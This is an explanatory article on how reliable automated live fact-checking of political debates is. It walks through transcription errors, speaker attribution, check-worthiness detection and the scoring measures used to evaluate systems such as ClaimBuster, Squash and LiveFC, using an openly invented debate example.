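# How reliable automated live fact-checking is, and where it fails

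## What an automated live fact-checking system does and how its reliability is measured

Automated live fact-checking uses software to pick out factual claims in a speech, debate or press conference and publish a verdict on each one during the event or within minutes of it. It grew out of slower political fact-checking, in which journalists look up the records behind a statement and write an article about what they found. PolitiFact, a US site that rates politicians' statements from "True" to "Pants on Fire", is one of the best-known outlets. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues estimate in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (2017) that a typical article takes about a day to research and write. By then, most people who heard the claim have moved on. There is plenty of demand for faster fact-checking. When the US broadcaster NPR fact-checked the first presidential debate of 2016 live, the page drew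 7.4 million views and gave NPR's site its biggest day ever.

Software that does this job has to get several different things right in a row. An invented example shows what they are.

### One sentence from microphone to screen

Suppose Tom Reyes, who is challenging Governor Dana Hale, says during a televised debate, "Fourteen of our rural hospitals have shut since she took office, and she doesn't care."

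The software receives this as a stream of audio, cuts it into short segments and converts them to text with a speech recogniser. Problems tend to start with numbers and names. If the transcript has "forty" in place of "fourteen", every later stage will process a claim that Reyes never made.

Meanwhile, a separate program works out which speaker said which stretch of audio, a step called diarisation. *LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) describes a system of the same name that runs transcription and diarisation in parallel, then joins the results by their timestamps. Diarisation only labels a voice as "speaker 2", so something else has to supply the name Reyes. If Hale talks over the end of Reyes's sentence, the software may credit part of it to her.

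The system next has to find the claims in the text. Claim detection picks out check-worthy claims, which are factual statements that someone can check and that matter enough to the public to be worth checking. The number of hospitals qualifies, but "she doesn't care" does not, because nobody can check it. The sentence also has to make sense on its own, because a web search for "she" and "our" will find nothing useful. Claim normalisation fills in the missing details and gives something like "Fourteen rural hospitals in the state have closed since Governor Dana Hale took office in January 2023." LiveFC does this rewriting before claim detection, using a large language model (LLM), which is an AI model trained on text. An LLM can also read evidence and write a verdict with reasons.

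The system then searches for documents that bear on the claim, a step called evidence retrieval. LiveFC breaks the claim into questions, such as "How many rural hospitals have closed in the state since January 2023?", and sends them to web search engines, Wikipedia, an index of scholarly articles and a collection of 280,000 published fact-checks. Suppose the search returns the state's licensing list, showing nine closures, and a hospital association's report, showing fourteen. The report's total is higher because it includes five hospitals that stopped admitting inpatients but kept an emergency room open.

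The system uses these to produce a verdict, the label it gives the claim, such as supported, disputed or not enough evidence. LiveFC compares the claim with each piece of evidence separately, marks it supported or refuted, and takes the majority. In this example, one document supports the claim and the other refutes it. A newspaper story repeating the association's figure would create a majority for "supported" without adding any information, and the method would not address the real question of whether a hospital with no inpatient beds has "shut".

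Finally, the system shows the verdict on screen. That might be forty seconds after Reyes spoke, when Hale is already answering a question about schools, so a viewer who looks up and sees "Disputed" could easily think it refers to Hale.

Errors at one stage carry into later stages, so a good score for one component is fairly weak evidence that the whole system is reliable. If five stages each handled 95 percent of sentences correctly and their errors were independent, only about 77 percent of sentences would get through all five without an error. Real errors tend to cluster, which would raise that figure somewhat. A muffled sentence, for example, is hard both to transcribe and to attribute.

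### History

Soon after Bill Adair started PolitiFact in 2007, readers asked to see its ratings appear on live television. Adair recalls in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (2021) that he mocked this up in PowerPoint, but the technology to build it did not exist yet. In December 2014 Hassan and colleagues began work on ClaimBuster, a program that scores each sentence for how likely it is to contain a claim worth checking. By October 2015 it was tweeting checkable lines live from a Republican primary debate, as First Draft reported in *In search of fact-checking's holy grail*, and it went on to score the closed captions of all the primary and general election debates of the 2016 race. Adair's team at Duke University then connected ClaimBuster to a database of published fact-checks to create Squash, which they tested from 2019 until they ended the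 project in 2021, with too few fact-checks for it to draw on. LiveFC followed in 2024 and ran on that year's first presidential debate. In autumn 2026 live fact-checking spread to state races. Verum Signal's *The 2026 debates, claim by claim* (2026) lists 1,212 rated claims from 25 midterm debates in 12 states, and most of the debates were covered as they aired.

### Three designs

Squash and similar systems show existing fact-checks. They use claim matching, which means finding a published fact-check of the same or nearly the same claim. If PolitiFact had checked Reyes's hospital claim after an earlier speech, a summary of that article would pop up when he repeated it. A journalist has already reached the verdict, with time to think, so the system's errors come from choosing the wrong article. Adair's team could not guarantee that the old and new claims were the same, so it labelled the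 pop-ups "Related fact-check". The system shows nothing if nobody has checked the claim before.

LiveFC and Verum Signal check new claims against evidence. This is the more ambitious design because it can check claims that no journalist has examined. It also means that software judges the claim about Reyes's hospitals, using whatever documents it found in the time available.

Other tools only assist human fact-checkers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, makes software that splits news sites, live television, podcasts and social media into single sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. A classifier labels each claim by type and discards those that fact-checkers can't use, such as predictions. Another component looks for repeats of claims that Full Fact has already checked. Journalists then do the checking, so a false alarm wastes a little of their time but doesn't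 reach viewers. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use these tools daily, and before the 2026 midterms Full Fact was offering them to American newsrooms too, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network.

The same software can serve in more than one of these roles. Fact-checkers at the Danish outlet Tjekdet used LiveFC as an assistant during the European Parliament election of June 2024, and an editing tool added to Squash let a person reject bad matches. An error rate should therefore be reported along with who, if anyone, reviewed the software's output before the public saw it.

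### The measures

Most published figures for these systems come from simple counting. For example, an evaluator might compare a system's verdicts on 100 claims with reference verdicts that everyone agrees to treat as correct. The counts below are invented.

| | System: "disputed" | System: "supported" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: false | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Reference: true | 4 | 76 | 80 |
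| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that the system was right to flag. It marked 16 claims as disputed and 12 of them really were false, so precision for that label is 12/16, or 0.75. Recall is the share of items it should have flagged that it did flag: 12 of the 20 false claims, or 0.60. The two pull against each other, since a system that flags more will usually catch more falsehoods and also accuse more true statements. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

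F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so flagging everything in sight does not buy a good F1.

For the "supported" label, precision is 76/84, recall is 76/80 and F1 is 0.93. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, here 0.80, so it counts the rare label as heavily as the common one. That matters for political speech if most checkable statements are true. The system in the table got 88 of 100 claims right, but it labelled 8 of the 20 false claims "supported". A system that labelled every claim "supported" would get 80 right, but its macro-F1 would be 0.44.

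Researchers use the same measures for claim detection, with "worth checking" and "not worth checking" as the labels. The size of the test set matters in both cases. V and Setty tested LiveFC's components on 100 sentences, of which 38 are check-worthy claims, and 12 of those claims are false. Catching or missing one more false claim changes recall for that label by about eight percentage points.

Word error rate is the number of words a transcript wrongly substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Reyes's remark up to "office" has eleven words, so transcribing "fourteen" as "forty" gives a rate of 1/11, or 9 percent. Dropping "of" would also give 9 percent, though it wouldn't change the meaning. Because the measure counts every error equally, a low rate is a good sign but doesn't guarantee that the words a verdict depends on are correct.

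Delay is the time between the end of the spoken claim and the appearance of the verdict. V and Setty describe LiveFC as working within seconds, and in *Live press conferences, claim by claim*, Verum Signal promises a result "usually in under a minute". "Usually" allows for some slower results, which may well involve the hard claims, so any report of typical delay should also cover the longest delays.

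Abstention means giving no verdict when the evidence or the system's confidence is too weak. Verum Signal has a "Not verifiable" label for claims that the available sources can neither confirm nor rule out. LiveFC's final step, by contrast, chooses only between supported and refuted, after an earlier step has filtered out unrelated evidence. Abstaining changes all the other measures. Suppose the system in the table had withheld its verdict on 20 claims, including 8 of the 12 it got wrong. It would then be right on 76 of 80 claims, or 95 percent, without being any better at telling true from false. A system that gives verdicts only on the easiest tenth of the claims in a debate could look nearly perfect. Any accuracy figure should therefore appear with the share of claims that received a verdict.

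### Why a debate is harder than a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of examples with known answers, cleaned up in ways that a live system's input is not. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) describes ClaimBuster's dataset of 23,533 sentences from US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. Its creators started from finished transcripts, identified the speakers with parsing rules and human help, kept only what the candidates said, and removed every sentence shorter than five words.

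Live debates have worse sound than clean recordings. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) cites a word error rate of about 2.5 percent for the speech recogniser Whisper on clean audiobook recordings, and about 18 percent on a large podcast collection. The podcast figure dates from 2020, before Whisper, so part of the gap is due to older software. But debates may be harder to transcribe than podcasts, because podcasters sit close to a microphone and debaters interrupt each other.

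Live systems also lack some of the context around a claim. People who labelled sentences for ClaimBuster could press a button to see the four preceding sentences, and they did so about 14 percent of the time. Chun and colleagues report a test in which a program judged claims from two-person conversations. Its F1 was 0.68 with only the previous 15 seconds and 0.71 with the full dialogue. The difference is modest and comes from one program on one dataset, but it points to a handicap that every live system has, since the rest of the conversation has not happened yet.

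The evidence may not exist yet either. Reyes might quote a figure that the state released that morning, or one that only his campaign has seen. Researchers who test a system months later will find plenty of articles about the claim, perhaps including a fact-check that gives the answer. This causes leakage, which means the test result is inflated because the system had access to information that a live system would not have had. Researchers can prevent leakage by restricting the test to point-in-time evidence, meaning documents that existed when the claim was made.

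A newspaper editor reads a fact-check before it is published, but a live verdict appears before anyone reviews it. Verum Signal reviews flagged ratings after each debate and changed 43 of them over the autumn season, with public correction notes, but viewers who saw the original rating on the night have no particular reason to look for a correction. A wrong verdict in a debate also matters more than a wrong answer on a benchmark, which lowers a score by a fraction of a point, because voters see the verdict next to a candidate's name. Adair's team found that Squash picked the wrong fact-check too often to run unattended, and concluded that a person had to monitor what it displayed until the matching improved.

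### Whose verdict counts as correct

All these scores need reference verdicts, but no complete list of true and false political statements exists. Researchers mostly use the work of professional fact-checkers. This is sensible because these journalists publish their sources and reasoning, so an outsider can see why they ruled as they did, and they have usually spent far longer than a minute on each verdict. Hassan and colleagues compared the sentences ClaimBuster selected with those that CNN, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org chose to check in 2016. V and Setty compared LiveFC's verdicts on the 2024 debate with PolitiFact's.

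Human fact-checkers also work live, so they can be compared with automated systems under more nearly equal conditions. PolitiFact's *Live fact-check* (2026) covered a Massachusetts Senate primary debate in real time on August 3. PolitiFact also fact-checked a Maine Senate debate live on October 8, as *Media Monitor* (2026) noted, and Verum Signal rated 63 claims from the same broadcast.

Human fact-checks are an imperfect standard for measuring a system's reliability. Fact-checkers do not always agree, even about what to check. *It Takes Nine to Smell a Rat* (2019) found that when nine organisations covered the four general-election debates of 2016, at least one of them picked 880 sentences, but all nine picked only one of these. The organisations were following their own editorial lines and not trying to be exhaustive, as *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political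 Debates* (2019) points out, so a system that flags a sentence they all skipped is not necessarily wrong. Human fact-checks may also cover only a small share of a system's verdicts. For the 2024 debate, PolitiFact's work gave V and Setty 30 claims to compare with LiveFC's 691 verdicts, leaving more than 650 verdicts without a comparison. PolitiFact's scale also has six ratings and LiveFC's has two, so someone has to decide whether "Half True" counts as supported or disputed before computing a score.

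## Turning live speech into text with the right speaker attached

Transcription and diarisation software works well on clean recordings of one person speaking at a time. Debates are messier, and a live system has to work out who said what before the debate ends.

### Transcribing before the sentence is over

Most speech recognisers work on finished recordings and process a stretch of audio as a whole, so they can use later sounds to work out earlier words. If a speaker mumbles the start of "fourteen of our rural hospitals", the rest of the phrase makes "fourteen" more likely than "four teens". *Voxtral Realtime* (2026), which describes a recogniser built for live use, explains that a live system has to produce words before the speaker has said what follows.

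LiveFC transcribes the live stream in short segments with Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser designed for complete recordings. A voice activity detector first removes silence and background noise, which V and Setty say makes transcription more efficient and improves the transcripts. Chun and colleagues point out that the detector can also clip the beginning or end of someone's turn. If Governor Hale answers, "No hospital has closed because of me," and the detector misses the first word, the transcript contains the opposite claim.

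Waiting slightly longer recovers most of the accuracy that a live recogniser loses. On short English recordings, Voxtral Realtime got 9.95 percent of words wrong at a delay of 0.24 seconds and 7.72 percent at 2.4 seconds. The same company's offline recogniser, which works on finished recordings, got 7.27 percent wrong. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) lists English error rates for another system of 13.38 percent at a delay of 0.4 seconds and 11.78 percent offline.

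A fact-checking system that will spend half a minute looking for evidence can easily wait two more seconds, whereas a voice assistant has to reply almost at once. It can also transcribe each sentence again once the speaker has finished it. *Decode Early, Verify Late* (2026) describes a fast way to do this by keeping the rough live transcripts as drafts and reusing them at the end of the turn. The final transcript arrived a median of 44 milliseconds later. So working live need not reduce accuracy much, and the sound itself is usually a bigger problem.

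### Noise, crosstalk and language

The gap between audiobooks and podcasts suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the recording. V and Setty don't report a word error rate for LiveFC, so the best guide is how other recognisers do on similar speech. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) tested two speech models on European Parliament speeches and phone calls. *Lightweight Target-Speaker-Based Overlap Transcription for Practical Streaming ASR* (Pražák, Kunešová and Psutka, 2025) ran a live transcriber on ten hours of Czech television debates chosen for their frequent interruptions. *TRILOGUE* (Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues, 2026) ran Whisper on scripted conversations in three languages.

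| Speech | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, English | 7% | Waldendorf and colleagues |
| European Parliament, German | 12–13% | Waldendorf and colleagues |
| Phone calls, English | 19–21% | Waldendorf and colleagues |
| Czech TV debates, one person speaking | 3.7% | Pražák and colleagues |
| Czech TV debates, crosstalk | 68% | Pražák and colleagues |
| Scripted conversations, English | 4.2% | Chun and colleagues |
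| Scripted conversations, Russian | 12.2% | Chun and colleagues |
| Scripted conversations, Kazakh | 68.5% | Chun and colleagues |

The recognisers and recordings differ, so small gaps between rows don't mean much. But the jump from 3.7 to 68 percent comes from one recogniser on one set of programmes. Crosstalk took up 16 percent of the running time but contained about a quarter of the words, because two or more people were talking at once. Going by the published error rates, it produced roughly 85 percent of all the errors.

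When two people talk at once, a recogniser built for one voice tends to follow the dominant speaker and drop the other. In real meetings, the system in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) recovered only about 18 percent of the words of whichever speaker it picked up second. In a debate, fact-checking software may therefore give a verdict on a claim but never receive the other candidate's quick rebuttal. Pražák and colleagues added a second model that ran once for each recent speaker, using a sample of that person's voice to pick out their words. This cut the error rate in crosstalk substantially, to 36 percent, but that is still far too high to base verdicts on. Muting candidates when it isn't their turn would probably help more.

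Synthetic speech partly explains the gap between English and Russian, since all the English conversations in *TRILOGUE* used it and it is easy to transcribe. Recording quality is less likely to explain the Kazakh result. Listeners rated the intelligibility of 99 percent of the human Kazakh recordings as good or excellent, but Whisper still got 68 percent of the words wrong. Later stages of a fact-checking system could not reliably check a Kazakh debate from transcripts with that many errors.

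### Words that nobody spoke

Recognisers sometimes produce fluent text with no basis in the audio, which researchers call hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 1 percent of Whisper transcripts contained invented content, and that about 38 percent of those were potentially harmful or misleading. Long pauses made hallucination more common. The version of Whisper that LiveFC uses produced text for 40 percent of clips with no speech, which is a good reason to run a voice activity detector first.

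In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) looked for inventions in transcripts of real speech by running seven recognisers on company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. They selected the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most and paid annotators to mark every transcribed word that didn't match the audio. On average, 31 percent of the transcripts contained an invention, but this is a poor guide to ordinary rates because the clips were chosen to be hard. Each recogniser's ten most frequent invented phrases, typically ones like "thank you" and "okay", made up 55 percent of its inventions on average, and a fact-checking system would discard those. However, even for the recognisers with the mildest inventions, an LLM rated more than a quarter of the inventions as severely distorting the meaning.

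Parliamentary speech seems to lead to less invented text. Waldendorf and colleagues found it in 1.1 percent of English sentences and about 6 percent of German ones. Their automatic labelling detected only 44 percent of the cases that people had marked in a sample, so the true rates are probably about twice as high. At 2 percent for English, a debate of a thousand sentences would include about twenty with invented text, though only some of those would look like claims worth checking.

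### Why word error rate understates the harm

Word error rate gives all these mistakes equal weight, so it can make a harmless transcript look worse than a dangerous one. At the 2020 Democratic convention, former Iowa governor Tom Vilsack spoke about "the powerful storm that swept through Iowa last week". Adair recalls that Squash's recogniser produced "Armpit sweat through the last week is taking a terrible toll on our farmers". That transcript gets 8 of 17 words wrong, or 47 percent, but it is fairly harmless because no fact-checker has written about armpit sweat and anyone who reads the line can see that something went wrong.

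Now suppose Hale says, "We have not closed a single hospital," and the recogniser drops "not". Only one word in seven (14 percent) is wrong, but in the transcript she admits closing one. The system might then search the records, find that she closed none, and mark her true statement as disputed.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, compare two speech recognisers' transcripts of a sentence from a TED talk. One left out the "not" in "you have not changed the story" and had an error rate of 8 percent. The other kept the "not" but added "uh" and "well", and had an error rate of 17 percent, so the transcript with the reversed meaning scored better on the usual measure. The researchers used an LLM to judge which errors changed the meaning in context, and its judgements matched human annotators' fairly well (F1 of 0.84). Across seven recognisers, between 31 and 66 percent of the word errors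 fell in passages where the meaning changed. The recogniser with the lowest overall error rate did not have the fewest harmful errors.

Names and numbers are as risky as negations. Pražák and colleagues list uncommon words, such as foreign names and places, as one of the two main sources of error in broadcast transcription, along with crosstalk. Wrong words also tend to sound like the right ones, as *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) notes, so "fifteen" is more likely to become "fifty" than something absurd. An editor who skims the transcript will spot an absurd word but has no reason to doubt "fifty". Accents can make this worse. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026), which studies how transcription errors affect document search, reports that corrupted names and severe garbling frequently occurred together in transcripts of Nigerian speech.

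Medical researchers have started to count some of the harmful errors separately. *Beyond WER* (2026) measures the share of consultations in which the transcript reverses a clinical detail, such as turning "no fever" into "fever". Developers of live fact-checking systems could publish a similar figure for errors in the numbers, names and negations in check-worthy claims, which would be much more informative than an overall word error rate.

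### How LiveFC works out who is speaking

For diarisation, LiveFC uses a method from Coria, Bredin and colleagues (2021), in *Overlap-aware low-latency online speaker diarization based on end-to-end local segmentation*. Every 500 milliseconds, the program takes the latest five seconds of audio and goes through these steps:

1. A neural network estimates the probability that each voice is active at each moment. Two voices can be active at once.
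2. The program keeps the voices whose probability rises above 0.65 and ignores the rest. V and Setty chose this threshold to reduce false detections.
3. It converts each remaining voice into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the voice sounds. Two recordings of the same person should have embeddings that are close together.
4. It compares these embeddings with its stored centroids. A centroid combines the embeddings of one speaker from earlier in the debate.
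5. It assigns voices to centroids so that the total distance is as small as possible, and never assigns two voices from the same five seconds to one centroid.
6. If a voice is more than 0.75 away from every centroid, the program creates a new speaker.

The matching is necessary because the neural network numbers the voices separately in each buffer, so "voice 1" can be Hale in one buffer and Reyes in the next. The program chooses the assignment *m* that minimises Σ d(m(i), eᵢ), where eᵢ is the embedding of voice i, m(i) is the centroid assigned to that voice, and d is the distance between the two.

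Suppose the program already has centroids for Hale and Reyes, and they are now talking over each other. The distances below are invented.

| | Hale's centroid | Reyes's centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Voice A | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Voice B | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Both voices are closest to Hale's centroid, but they can't both be Hale. Assigning A to Hale and B to Reyes gives a total of 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. The reverse gives 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95, so the program chooses the first. Both distances are under 0.75, so it doesn't create a new speaker. If the moderator then speaks for the first time, at a distance of 0.82 from Hale and 0.91 from Reyes, the program creates a third speaker.

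The rule against sharing a centroid helps only when both people speak within the same five seconds. If Reyes had spoken alone with voice B's distances, the program would have credited his words to Hale. Lowering the 0.75 threshold might also make the program treat a candidate who gets angry as a new speaker, while raising it might make the program merge the moderator with a candidate.

V and Setty don't report how often LiveFC picks the wrong speaker. Coria and colleagues tested the original method on VoxConverse, a collection of recordings with several speakers. Their live method attributed 8.2 percent of the speech to the wrong speaker with a five-second delay, and 11.7 percent with a one-second delay. An offline system, which could go over the finished recording several times, got 3.5 percent wrong. LiveFC uses a newer neural network for the first step, so it may do better than the original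 live method. On another dataset, the live method improved as it collected more speech from each person, and nearly matched the offline system after five minutes. Opening statements are therefore at risk of being attributed to the wrong speaker, although candidates interrupt each other less then.

Crosstalk damages diarisation as well as transcription. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) compares ways of handling it in 20 meetings. When a system identified people from audio with mixed voices, its error rate after identification was 68 percent, compared with 41 percent when it identified them from clean audio only. The transcription was about equally good in both cases. Coria and colleagues' method already gives less weight to overlapping speech when it builds embeddings.

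Matching words to speakers by their timestamps can also go wrong. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) tested Google's Gemini models on long videos with several speakers. The models' error rates were between 23 and 44 percent when only the words and speakers had to be right, but often above 100 percent when the timing had to be right too. (The rate can pass 100 percent because inserted words count as errors.) LiveFC uses different models, but any system that matches text to speakers by timestamp can assign the end of one candidate's sentence to the other if the timestamps are slightly off.

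A wrong speaker label can also change the claim itself. If Reyes says, "I never took money from the hospital chains," and the system attributes it to Hale, it may rewrite the sentence with Hale's name and check her donations. Chun and colleagues mention the risk of misattribution in their paper on audio platforms but don't measure it.

Identifying the speaker correctly helps viewers only if they can see who made the claim. Squash left each pop-up on screen for 15 seconds, during which the candidates might make two more claims. Adair's team realised that viewers might not know whose statement a "False" rating referred to. LiveFC avoids some of this confusion by listing each claim with its speaker.

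### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose Reyes says sarcastically, "Oh sure, not a single hospital has closed." Even a transcript with every word right loses the sarcasm, which leaves the system with a false claim to attribute to him. Quotation causes similar trouble when a speaker marks it only by changing his voice, as in "You know what we hear from her office? Crime is down. Everyone's safe." Emphasis matters too, since "we didn't close *that* hospital" suggests that they closed another one.

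Chun and colleagues cite research showing that people often take sarcasm literally when they can't hear the voice. They also cite a study of political debates in which software got better at finding check-worthy claims when it used audio as well as text. In some conditions, software using only audio did better than software using only text.

It is less clear that sound helps a system judge whether a claim is true. Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026) tested this in *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* with 1,000 short conversations. An LLM wrote each one around a real political claim that human fact-checkers had rated, but the LLM did not see the rating. Half the claims were true. A speech synthesiser turned the scripts into about ten hours of audio. The researchers trained one model on automatic transcripts and another on the audio, then combined their predictions. The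 models did not look up evidence, so they could rely only on the conversation and what they had learned in training.

The scores below are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the model received | Audio | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.651 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| Claim and two sentences before | 0.713 | 0.779 | 0.779 |
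| Claim and two sentences on each side | 0.686 | 0.780 | 0.765 |
| Whole conversation | 0.784 | 0.819 | 0.839 |

Text beat audio in every setting, and combining them never gave a statistically significant improvement over text alone. Adding the two sentences after a claim to the two before it made no measurable difference (second and third rows), which is encouraging for live systems.

The synthetic voices limit what the study can show about tone. The LLM that wrote the scripts didn't know which claims were false, so there was little reason for the voices to sound different on those claims. Real politicians' voices might change more when they say something false. Even so, a confident voice is weak evidence that a claim about, say, the number of hospital closures is true. Sound is probably more useful for judging whether the speaker is sincerely making a claim.

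## Choosing which sentences to check

US general-election presidential debates between 1960 and 2016 averaged about 970 sentences each, based on the counts in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*. Most of those sentences contained nothing to fact-check, because the candidates were thanking the moderator, talking about their parents or saying what they would do in office. Claim detection is supposed to discard these sentences and keep the check-worthy claims. When it drops a check-worthy claim, the mistake is easy to overlook because the claim never gets a verdict that could turn out to be wrong.

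### From sentence scores to prompts

Hassan and colleagues trained ClaimBuster to score sentences using examples that people had labelled. The program records features of each sentence, such as its words, their parts of speech, its sentiment and the types of things it mentions. In "I was in a state where my legislature was 87 percent Democrat", one feature is a quantity. The program then learns which features tend to go with the "check-worthy" label.

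Newer detectors usually start with a language model already trained on a large amount of general text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on labelled sentences until it predicts the labels well. They don't have to specify in advance that features such as percentages matter. LiveFC fine-tunes a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa-Large, in this way.

Developers can also skip the training and describe the task to an LLM in a prompt. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) uses a prompt with six examples to get a score between 0 and 1 from an LLM. The prompt places high-stakes claims with numbers or studies at the top of the scale, hearsay and isolated incidents lower down, and greetings and personal stories near the bottom. A newsroom can change its criteria by editing the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model may need new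 labels. But a large model has to process every sentence, which is too slow and expensive for the startup that Amatya and colleagues describe.

### What the labellers meant by "check-worthy"

The people who labelled ClaimBuster's data put each sentence in one of three categories. A check-worthy sentence made a factual claim whose truth the public would want to know, such as "he voted against that 127 times". An unimportant sentence made a factual claim that the public wouldn't care about, such as "I am a son of a Methodist minister". The rest, such as "We need to cut the business tax rate in America", made no factual claim. The labellers judged about 24 percent of the sentences check-worthy and 10 percent unimportant, and found no factual claim in the other 66 percent.

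The researchers relied on the 101 labellers who did best out of 405. Of those 101, 86 were university students and four were journalists. For 93 percent of sentences, it took two or three of these people to settle each label.

The researchers mixed in test sentences with known answers, and the top labellers got only 5 percent of them wrong. That figure probably understates their error rate on sentences in general. Three experts had already agreed on the answers, so the test sentences were probably easier than average, and the researchers chose the top labellers for doing well on them. The researchers also told people to skip any sentence they weren't confident about, and at least one top labeller skipped about a fifth of the sentences.

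Trained linguists disagree quite often too. Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025), in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, had three of them label sentences from the Israeli parliament using similar categories. All three chose the same label for 57 percent of 65 sentences. Their average kappa was 0.58. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

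If two people would agree on 40 percent of sentences by chance, a kappa of 0.58 means they agreed on about 75 percent. Even this somewhat overstates agreement, because the researchers left out sentences where the linguists disagreed about which claims the sentence contained.

The quality of labels like these limits how good a detector trained and tested on them can be. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes that labellers' backgrounds and expertise affect what they consider check-worthy, so some check-worthy sentences are mislabelled, and a detector that correctly flags one is scored as making an error.

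Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) tried to set clearer criteria in *MultiCW*. They count a claim as check-worthy if it matters for public policy or safety, is in dispute, could influence opinion or behaviour, or comes from a public figure or institution with wide influence. The last criterion excludes almost no claims in a debate, because every candidate is a public figure.

*ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) argues that detectors should look for verifiable claims rather than important ones, because importance varies too much between institutions, regions and periods. Verifiability is more objective, but 64 percent of the sentences in the paper's test set of political speech are verifiable. Even with a perfect detector, someone would still have to decide which of those matter.

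### Why a good score can hide many false alarms

In 2024, V and Setty reported a macro-F1 of 0.899 for LiveFC's claim detector on their 100 test sentences, 38 of which were check-worthy. The best LLM they tried, GPT-4, scored 0.695. The detector's high score depends heavily on those 38 sentences.

Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of check-worthy sentences and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. A debate has 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are check-worthy. The detector selects 90 of those 100. It also selects 90 of the other 900, so only half of its selections are right. The same detector looks much better on a test set with more check-worthy sentences:

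| Check-worthy sentences per 1,000 | Right selections | Wrong selections | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0.79 |
| 240 (as in ClaimBuster's data) | 216 | 76 | 74% | 0.87 |
| 380 (as in LiveFC's test) | 342 | 62 | 85% | 0.90 |
| 500 (as in MultiCW) | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.90 |

When 380 of every thousand sentences are check-worthy, this hypothetical detector gets almost the same score as LiveFC. LiveFC's result is therefore compatible with a detector that would be wrong half the time if only a tenth of the sentences were check-worthy.

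The share of check-worthy sentences in a debate depends on who labels them and which sentences they count. ClaimBuster's figure of 24 percent excludes moderators, questioners and sentences shorter than five words. If none of the excluded sentences is check-worthy, including them lowers the share to about 17 percent. The hypothetical detector's precision would then be about 65 percent.

Amatya and colleagues found a more extreme case with Gemma 3 4B, a small LLM that is cheap to run. On 2,740 sentences from the 2016 debates, it flagged 90 percent of the check-worthy ones but also 57 percent of the rest, so only 36 percent of the sentences it flagged were check-worthy.

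### Current detectors

CheckThat! is an annual competition in which research teams test fact-checking software on shared data. Its tasks included check-worthiness in 2024 and claim normalisation in 2025. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) lists three tasks for 2026: finding the scientific papers that social media posts refer to, checking claims about numbers and dates, and writing full fact-checking articles. The 2024 data is therefore still a useful test for claim detectors, and Amatya and colleagues used its English portion along with the 2016 debates.

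The table gives their F1 scores for the check-worthy label.

| Detector | 2016 debates (26% check-worthy) | CheckThat! 2024 (34% check-worthy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Startup's fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-Large | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, prompted | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The model in the third row is the same type as LiveFC's and was fine-tuned on similar data, and two of the three researchers work at Factiverse, the company behind LiveFC. Its macro-F1 on the 2016 debates works out at 0.70, well below LiveFC's 0.899. For a detector like the invented one, the lower share of check-worthy sentences would explain a drop of only about 0.02. A more likely reason is that LiveFC's 100 test sentences came from Factiverse's own production system, as did some of its training data, so they were probably more familiar to the model than an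 unseen debate would be. The two models aren't identical, but 0.70 on 2,740 debate sentences is a better guide to live performance than 0.90 on 100.

Prompted LLMs have also overtaken the fine-tuned model in this comparison, which reverses V and Setty's 2024 result. Fine-tuned models still did better in other recent papers, but those papers mostly tested older LLMs. Goldin and colleagues tested 56 Hebrew sentences and got 77 to 79 percent accuracy from fine-tuned models. GPT-4 reached at best 61 percent with examples in the prompt and 30 percent without them. Hyben and colleagues got 92 percent from fine-tuned models and 79 percent from the best of 15 LLMs, none of which were given examples.

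That 92 percent should also be treated with caution, partly because half of the test sentences are check-worthy by design. In the formal half of the data, the check-worthy claims came mainly from fact-checking articles and the others from Wikipedia, so a model could do well just by recognising Wikipedia's style. Accuracy on informal text, which is closer to speech, was about 87 percent.

Amatya and colleagues also tried a cheap way to improve a detector without retraining it. The program finds the *k* labelled sentences most similar in meaning to the new one and checks how far off the detector was on those:

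corrected score = original score + average of (human label − detector's score) over the *k* similar sentences

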